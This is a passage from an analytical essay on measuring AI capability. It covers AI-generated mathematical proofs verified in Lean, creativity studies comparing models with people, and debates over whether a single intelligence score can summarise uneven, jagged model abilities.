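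The searches relied on a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. You start with a family of curves that all have a high rank, then search it for curves of even higher rank. The new curves are a peak in one sense, since nobody had found any like them, but finding them required no new representation. They also don't settle the main question of whether ranks have any limit.

Choosing a good question takes originality too. Yang-Hui He and colleagues proposed a "Birch Test", named after the mathematician Bryan Birch, which a machine passes if it produces an interesting conjecture without human help. The conjecture must be clear enough to state and hard enough to occupy mathematicians. He says that no major conjecture raised by AI has passed yet. Serious mathematicians also chose nearly all the problems behind the summer's best-known AI results. This may reflect how people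 use AI as much as what it can do, since they have mostly given it existing problems to solve.

### Creativity tests

Unlike mathematics, open-ended work has no right answers, so researchers often give models the same tests of divergent thinking that they give people. Most models do well on average. In 2025, Niklas Holzner and colleagues combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants in total and found no significant difference in creativity between AI and people.

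In two studies of creativity, the best people clearly outperformed the models. In a 2026 study, Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues compared several models with 100,000 people at naming ten words as different from one another as possible. GPT-4 beat the human average, but the more creative half of the participants did better, on average, than every model tested. In 2025, Jennifer Haase and colleagues tested 14 models, partly by asking for unusual uses for everyday objects. Only 0.28% of the models' answers matched the top 10% of human answers.

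Similarity among a model's answers would explain a high average with few outstanding answers. Suppose people's scores average 100 with a standard deviation of 15, so an answer needs about 119 to be in the top 10%. If a model averages 107 with a standard deviation of 4, about 0.1% of its answers will reach 119. If the model's standard deviation were also 15, about 21% would reach it.

The models' answers were very similar. GPT-4 Turbo put "ocean" in more than 90% of its word lists in Bellemare-Pepin's study, while people's most common word, "car", was in only 1.4% of theirs. Different models also give similar answers to one another. In 2025 Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked each of 25 models for 50 metaphors about time, and most of the answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver".

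All these models are now old, and a short word game is very different from scientific work. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto ran a more realistic test in 2024, in which experts rated a model's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. But when the model produced 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct. An idea can also seem original just because nobody has yet found its flaws. In a 2025 follow-up, 43 researchers each spent many hours carrying out either an AI idea or a human one. Ratings then fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas, which eliminated the AI ideas' lead.

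### Many attempts and a reliable checker

A system that rarely produces a good idea can still solve hard problems if it can make many attempts and identify which one worked. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). With 500 attempts, the chance is over 99%.

Tao's figure of a 1 or 2% success rate doesn't imply this, because it is the share of different problems solved, not the share of repeated attempts at one problem that succeed. A model might have a 1% chance on every problem, or it might be certain to solve one problem in a hundred and have no chance on the rest. More attempts at each problem would help greatly in the first case and not at all in the second.

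Generating more ideas also helps less when many of them are the same. Suppose each distinct idea has a 0.1% chance of working. With 4,000 distinct ideas, the chance that at least one works is 98%. If the 4,000 attempts contain only 200 distinct ideas, that chance falls to 18%.

The checker's accuracy matters just as much. Suppose one proof in 1,000 is correct and a referee accepts 1% of the wrong ones. The referee will pass about ten wrong proofs for every right one. If the referee instead accepts only one wrong proof in a million, nearly every proof that passes will be correct.

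Mathematics has such a checker in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel verifies every step of a proof. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Rubinstein ran the Riemann proof through two of them without finding an error. People still have to check that the statement in Lean means what they think it means.

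OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for only 127 of its 372 solutions. Three papers without Lean proofs have since been withdrawn, and none with them have, thezvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI*. This fits the argument, but about two-thirds of the solutions had no Lean proof, so it could easily be a coincidence.

Lean is even more useful when it checks intermediate steps, because the model can then build on partial progress, which Tao's jumping robot could not do without handholds. Suppose a proof has ten steps, and a model has a one-in-ten chance of getting each one right. Its chance of getting all ten right in a single attempt is one in ten billion. But if it can check each step before moving on, it will need about ten tries per step, or 100 in total.

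A checker can confirm that a step is correct, but not that it leads anywhere useful, so someone or something still has to choose a direction. In the Riemann proof, Alpöge did much of this himself over months of work, whereas OpenAI's agents usually started from a single prompt. Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that OpenAI had used 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Hindustan Times, this took 88 hours, which amounts to up to a century of combined working time.

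In mathematics, a model can substitute breadth for peak capability more easily than a person can, because a person has time for only a few serious attempts at a hard problem. A model with moderate ability in every field can try methods from all of them and keep whatever passes the checker. Its apparent peak therefore depends partly on how much computing its owner will pay for. But more attempts help only if the model has some chance of proposing the idea that the problem requires.

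Finding an idea by trial and error doesn't make it less original. Patel points out that the astronomer Johannes Kepler spent years trying out relationships between the planets' orbits, including one based on musical harmony. He eventually discovered that the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. People don't value that law any less because most of the other relationships he tried were wrong.

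Kepler had only six planets on which to test his law, too few to be sure that it was a law of nature and not a coincidence. Tao compares it with a law that Johann Bode later promoted, which used a simple number sequence to predict the planets' distances from the Sun. Bode's law fitted the known planets, and later Uranus and the asteroid Ceres, but it was badly wrong about Neptune.

Most fields have no equivalent of Lean. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. In science, a checker that tested only accuracy could reject a good new idea, because such an idea can at first be less accurate than the old one. Tao notes that Copernicus's model of the solar system was simpler than Ptolemy's but predicted the positions of the planets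 less accurately, until Kepler replaced its circles with ellipses.

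## When a single score of intelligence misleads

A system that can solve a famous mathematical problem but can't plan a wedding is hard to place on a single scale of intelligence, though many people still assume such a scale exists. According to *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, the philosophers Eddy Chen and David Danks and two colleagues have answered yes. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that nobody can rank minds on a single scale without making arbitrary choices.

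### The argument against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to what they call the linear model of intelligence, in which AI climbs from narrow systems below us, through human-level intelligence, to superintelligence. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and it is more general the wider the range of goals and environments.
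2. There are a great many kinds of goal and environment, and a mind can do well in some and badly in others.
3. No list of them is definitive, and there is no uniquely right way to weight them.
4. Any single scale is therefore an arbitrary composite, and it loses a lot of information to the extent that different abilities are weakly correlated.

They conclude that a bizarre mistake doesn't show that an AI system lacks general intelligence, and that a high IQ score doesn't show that the system has the range of abilities a person with that score would have.

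The definition is common. A mind can be good at some things and bad at others and still be ranked against another mind. As with coverage, the weights matter only when each mind is better than the other at something, which is true of people and language models. A new model is often much easier to rank against its predecessor, because it is better at nearly everything.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that there is no neutral way to weight goals when measuring general intelligence. Even Legg and Hutter's measure depends on the choice of reference machine. But a particular purpose can supply the weights. A translation agency, for example, has good reason to give a system's French more weight than its chess. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept something close to this when they call general intelligence relative to the goals and environments of interest.

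Even arbitrary weights may barely affect rankings when tests correlate strongly. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine a formula, Model X, that scores a system's intelligence at 3.56, and say some about equally plausible Model Y will always give a very different result. Suppose X and Y each average five tests and share none. If every pair of tests correlates at *r*, the two averages will correlate at 5*r* / (1 + 4*r*). If *r* is 0.73, the average Ilić and Gignac found among language models, X and Y will correlate at 0.93. If *r* is 0.5, which is typical of people, they will correlate at 0.83, and if it is 0.1, at only 0.36. X and Y would therefore rank language models in nearly the same order. The argument depends mostly on the condition about weak correlations in its fourth step.

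Chilson and Schwitzgebel think correlations between abilities are weak even among people. They rely on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued that people have several specific intellectual abilities instead of a general one. Gardner may be right about how the mind works, but the positive manifold is strong evidence that people's test scores are not poorly correlated.

Their example of vision is more convincing. Attempts to build vision into computers have shown that recognising objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it isn't obvious that this ability belongs on the same scale as solving verbal puzzles. Nearly all adults can recognise the objects, so the ability accounts for hardly any of the differences in their IQ scores. A machine, however, may be able to solve the puzzles but not recognise the objects.

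### What a silly mistake shows

Some of the best-known silly mistakes come from programs that label pictures. A researcher can change a picture so slightly that people see no difference, but the program then gives it a completely wrong label. Critics have taken this as proof that the programs never learned what the labels mean.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which suggests instead that the programs respond consistently to patterns in the pictures that people can't see. Ilyas's team found that a program trained on altered pictures with the wrong labels could still label ordinary pictures fairly well, so the invisible patterns must carry real information. People have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, and we don't take these as evidence that we lack general intelligence.

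This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses a system because of one mistake. But mistakes are evidence about how well the system does that kind of task, and enough of them across enough tasks would count against its general intelligence on Chilson and Schwitzgebel's own definition. A mistake can also matter for practical reasons unrelated to intelligence. A hospital would be right to reject a program that misreads one scan in fifty, however well it did everything else.

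Chilson and Schwitzgebel also say that nobody should generalise from a test of one capacity to a system's overall capacities, which is too strict for comparisons between language models. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.73, scores on one account for about 53% of the variation in scores on the other, so a model's score on one is useful for predicting its score on the other.

### Two systems and five abilities

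The choice of average can matter as much as the choice of tests. Suppose a steady system scores 60 out of 100 on each of five abilities, while an uneven one scores 95 on three and 10 on the other two.

| Summary | Steady system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|
| Best score | 60 | 95 |
| Arithmetic mean | 60 | 61 |
| Geometric mean | 60 | 39 |
| Harmonic mean | 60 | 22 |
| Worst score | 60 | 10 |

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average, (95 + 95 + 95 + 10 + 10) / 5 = 61. The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of the five scores. The harmonic mean is 5 / (1/95 + 1/95 + 1/95 + 1/10 + 1/10). The uneven system is slightly ahead on the arithmetic mean and far behind on the other two.

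The uneven system's lead also depends on the weights. It has the higher arithmetic mean only if its three strong abilities make up more than 58.8% of the total weight, and with equal weights they make up 60%. If each weak ability counted for 21% of the total instead of 20%, the steady system would lead by 60 to 59.3.

The right summary depends on the job. In this example, each score is taken as the percentage chance of success at one task, and the tasks are assumed to be independent. If the job is a single task picked at random, the arithmetic mean is the right summary, and the systems perform about equally well. If the job requires all five tasks, the steady system succeeds 7.8% of the time (0.6⁵) and the uneven one only 0.9% of the time. If one success out of five is enough, the steady system fails about once in 100 jobs and the uneven one about once in 10,000.

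*On Jaggedness* (2026) distinguishes best-case from worst-case performance. Best-case performance matters most when one success is enough, as in the search for a proof that a computer can check, and worst-case performance when one failure could be catastrophic, as when a chatbot talks to someone who is mentally ill. People who care about different cases may disagree about how fast AI is improving, because the best scores keep rising while every model still makes some basic mistakes.

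*On Jaggedness* argues that judging a system by its worst ability can be incautious, even though it seems cautious. By the time the uneven system's worst score reaches 60, its other scores will probably be 95 or above. Anyone who watched only the worst score would have missed how powerful the system had become.

The uneven system's weaknesses also matter less if someone else can do the tasks it is bad at. Suppose a person is as good as the steady system, with a 60% chance at every task. If the uneven system does the three tasks it is good at and the person does the other two, they complete the whole job about 31% of the time (0.95³ × 0.6²). That is about four times as often as the person would alone, and 36 times as often as the uneven system would.

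This works only if the job can be divided and someone knows which tasks to hand over. If a task the uneven system does well can't be separated from one it does badly, the system will complete both only 9.5% of the time, compared with 36% for the person. *On Jaggedness* predicts that employers will reorganise jobs so that fewer tasks are tied together in this way. If they do, the uneven system could become more valuable without improving.

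### Penalties for imbalance

Some researchers want a score that penalises imbalance. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate performance on every essential ability, so a strength in one shouldn't make up for the absence of another. The proposed measure uses a family of averages:

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores. Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean, while values close to 0 approach the geometric mean. The lower *p* is, the more the weak scores pull the average down. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1 instead of choosing one value. The uneven system then scores about 40, while the steady one still scores 60.

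Fourati applies this to the ten abilities in "A Definition of AGI":

| Model | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

(The arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is a point higher than the total Hendrycks and colleagues published.)

GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories, and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing every zero with a millionth of the maximum score, but the result depends heavily on the replacement value. On Hendrycks's published figures, GPT-5's geometric mean is about 15 with Fourati's value, but it would be about 39 if zeros were replaced with 1% of the maximum. In practice, a system that remembered 1% of what it should would be nearly as forgetful as one that remembered a millionth.

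The score also depends on how finely a researcher divides the abilities. GPT-5 scored 60% for auditory processing because it recognised speech well, but it failed the tests of rhythm and musical judgment. When Fourati takes the geometric mean of the separate auditory skills, the 60% falls almost to zero. Fourati concludes that even 24% is optimistic. But a longer list of skills is more likely to include one that a system lacks completely, so a tester could make almost any system look incoherent by dividing its abilities finely enough.

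A deaf person who scored zero for auditory processing and 100% on the other nine abilities would have an arithmetic mean of 90% and a geometric mean, with Fourati's floor, of about 25%. The 25% figure is an absurd measure of the person's intelligence. The example shows that an ability can be important without being essential, so a researcher has to justify each penalty separately.

Fourati also points out that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, between about 10% and 18%, are closer to the combined score of 24% than to 58%. This is probably a coincidence. The combined score is low mainly because GPT-5 does poorly at storing lasting memories, which ARC-AGI-2 doesn't test.

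The penalty makes more sense if poor memory holds back everything else, in which case better memory should lead to large gains on long tasks. Raising GPT-5's memory storage score from zero to 30% would add only three points to its arithmetic mean, but would raise its geometric mean from about 15 to 54. Testers could check which change better reflects what the improved system can do. Fourati accepts that no single number can fully capture general intelligence, and recommends reporting the arithmetic mean alongside the stricter averages.

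### Benchmark scores and value in use

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans asks how much someone deciding whether to use a system can learn from its benchmark score. He compares the system's knowledge to a bridge. The pylons are the tasks it knows how to do. The spans between them are the tasks where it has to guess from similar ones, and longer spans sag more.

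Suppose a bridge's spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres long. An engineer who averages them gets 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 80% of the journey on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. The engineer's average might mislead a walker who feels safe only on spans of up to 6 metres.

Doubling the number of pylons would shorten the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The bridge would be safer, but the walker would still spend 80% of the time on the longer spans. In the same way, a model that learns more can become more reliable everywhere and stay just as uneven.

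In the full model, known tasks are scattered at random along a line, with an average of λ per unit of length. The average gap between known tasks is 1/λ, but a randomly chosen task falls in a gap that averages 2/λ, because long gaps contain more tasks. The expected squared error in a gap is a sixth of its length, so the expected squared error on a randomly chosen task is 1/(3λ). The system is worth adopting when 1/(3λ) is at most *q*, the largest average squared error a user can tolerate before the system becomes worse than not using it.

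This rule applies to users who can't tell the good answers from the bad ones. When *q* is 1/(3λ), such a user gains nothing on average. Someone who knew how reliable each answer was, and used only the good ones, would get about a third of the value of a perfect system. Knowing where a system is weak can therefore make it worth using even when its average score suggests it isn't.

The bridge example exaggerates the problem with ordinary benchmarks. The engineer wrongly counts every span equally, but a benchmark that samples tasks as often as users meet them would give long gaps the right weight. The more common problem is that users have different tasks. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), a later version of the paper, focuses on this problem. A system does worse in use than on a benchmark when an organisation's most common tasks are the ones the system handles worst.

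The uneven system averages 61, but a company that needs its strong abilities 90% of the time would see a success rate of 86.5%, while one that needs them 30% of the time would see 35.5%. The steady system would succeed 60% of the time at both. Gans recommends that developers publish results for each kind of task, so that organisations can apply their own weights.

### Matching abilities to demands

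You can't predict from weights alone whether a system will succeed at a particular task, because tasks of the same kind differ in difficulty. Prunty and colleagues compare this to the high jump. You can predict how an athlete will do at any height if you know that she can clear two metres, but not if you know only that she cleared 85% of her jumps, because the bar may have been low.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, measured both the demands of questions and the abilities of models. They wrote 18 scales for abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge such as natural science, and other sources of difficulty such as length. A language model rated the demands of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on each scale, from 0 to 5 or more. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 models. A model's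 ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it gets half of the questions right.

The ratings help to explain some puzzling scores. One small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, but 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, although both are meant to test mathematical reasoning. The model's ability on the main reasoning scales was between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K question requires a level of 2 or less on these scales, while the hard olympiad problems require 4 or 5. The model also did slightly worse on GPQA than on the easy version of OlymMATH because GPQA requires more scientific knowledge, though less reasoning.

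The researchers trained a program on the demands of questions that each model had got right or wrong, then used it to estimate the model's chance of success on other questions. When comparing a question the model got right with one it got wrong, the program gave the first a higher chance of success about 84% of the time on familiar kinds of task, 81% on new tasks and 75% on entirely new benchmarks. An average score does no better than chance, or 50%, because it gives the same prediction for every question.

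These are good results, but they don't show that a single ability score is useless, because any single score has to get 50% in this comparison. A fairer comparison would combine one ability score with a difficulty score for each question, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does for whole benchmarks. This could predict that a model will fail the harder questions, but not that a model without chemistry knowledge will fail an easy chemistry question. Zhou and colleagues report that smaller sets of their scales predicted less well, which suggests that the extra detail helps. They also accept that an average score has some use in choosing between systems.

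### One system for every job

Prunty's August 2026 study suggests that an average may sometimes be enough for that choice. For each of their five main work activities, 410 employees divided 100 points among the five mental abilities they thought most important. The researchers used these points to weight the profiles of six AI systems and calculate how well each suited 18 activities, from coding to building rapport.

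Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities. The researchers had used a weighted geometric mean, and they also tried averages that penalized weaknesses more or less heavily. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed first for 17 activities under every average, and lost its lead in administration only under the one that penalized weaknesses least. An employer choosing among these six systems would have done just as well with a single overall score.

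This is because the systems had similar strengths and weaknesses, so they differed mainly in overall level. The employees also gave similar answers for most activities, with planning, language and several kinds of memory near the top. The order of the weaker systems did change a little for social activities. For example, GPT-4o mini rose to the top of the middle group for building rapport.

The study doesn't show that Gemini 3.1 Pro would do any of these jobs well. The suitability scores are only comparative, and the researchers haven't checked them against results at work. Employees also described what the work demands of a person. A programmer may rely on careful planning where a language model recognises a familiar pattern, so weights that are right for a person could be wrong for a machine.

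### When one number is enough

Prunty's result shows what a single score can do. A single score is also easy to understand and track over time, while 18 separate scores can leave a buyer with no idea which system to choose. Someone who has to rank systems will combine the scores anyway, and an explicit formula is easier to criticise than an overall impression. In people, *g* predicts school grades fairly well even though psychologists disagree about what causes it.

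A single score is most reliable when the abilities it combines correlate strongly among the people or systems being compared. It also works for large differences. If one system leads another by 30 points and their profiles have roughly the same shape, almost any sensible weighting will put it first. A one-point difference, like that between the steady and uneven systems, means very little.

Gans's model supports the condition about shape. If progress shrinks every gap in a system's knowledge by the same proportion, the system's value to a user depends on a single index, 3λ*q*, which combines how much the system knows with how much error the user can tolerate. If progress fills some gaps faster than others, one number is no longer enough to determine that value. For example, gaps of 2 and 8 units have the same average as two gaps of 5, but in Gans's model they produce 36% more error.

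Krakauer's data tentatively suggest that the general factor in language models has weakened as developers specialise, so a single score that summarised the models of 2023 well may be a poorer summary of later ones.

A single score can be useful for one fixed purpose even if the abilities it combines don't correlate at all. A delivery company could score driving systems on accidents, delays and fuel, with each weighted by its cost. The company could soundly choose a system by that score, even if it didn't measure the systems' intelligence at all. But the company would need a different formula if one kind of accident were so serious that no saving in fuel could make up for it.

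### Carrying a score from people to machines

A person's IQ score is informative mainly because psychologists know how it relates to other things in people, and these relations may not hold in a machine. If verbal and perceptual scores correlate at 0.5, someone who scores 145 in verbal comprehension should score about 122 in perceptual reasoning, give or take 13 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the same verbal score, got 81, and GPT-4o scored more than 60 points below what its verbal score would predict. The tests were scored correctly, but it would be a mistake to use correlations from one population to make predictions about a member of another.

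An IQ test also leaves out abilities that nearly all adults share, such as remembering the test the next day or recognising a chair from behind. A machine with the same scores as a person may lack them, so Prunty and colleagues included basic abilities such as keeping track of hidden objects.

Prunty's team adds that the training data for models probably included many psychological tests. A model may pass a test of whether it understands other people's beliefs because the story was in its training data, and then fail when the situation is new. New questions would reduce this problem, but they wouldn't make the correlations found in humans apply to machines.

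To interpret a machine's score as we interpret a person's, researchers would have to check what it predicts in machines. They can do this when comparing similar models, where the correlations are often stronger than in people. Comparing a model with a person is harder, because even if both score 100 overall, the model could be far ahead in some abilities and unable to do things that almost any adult can.
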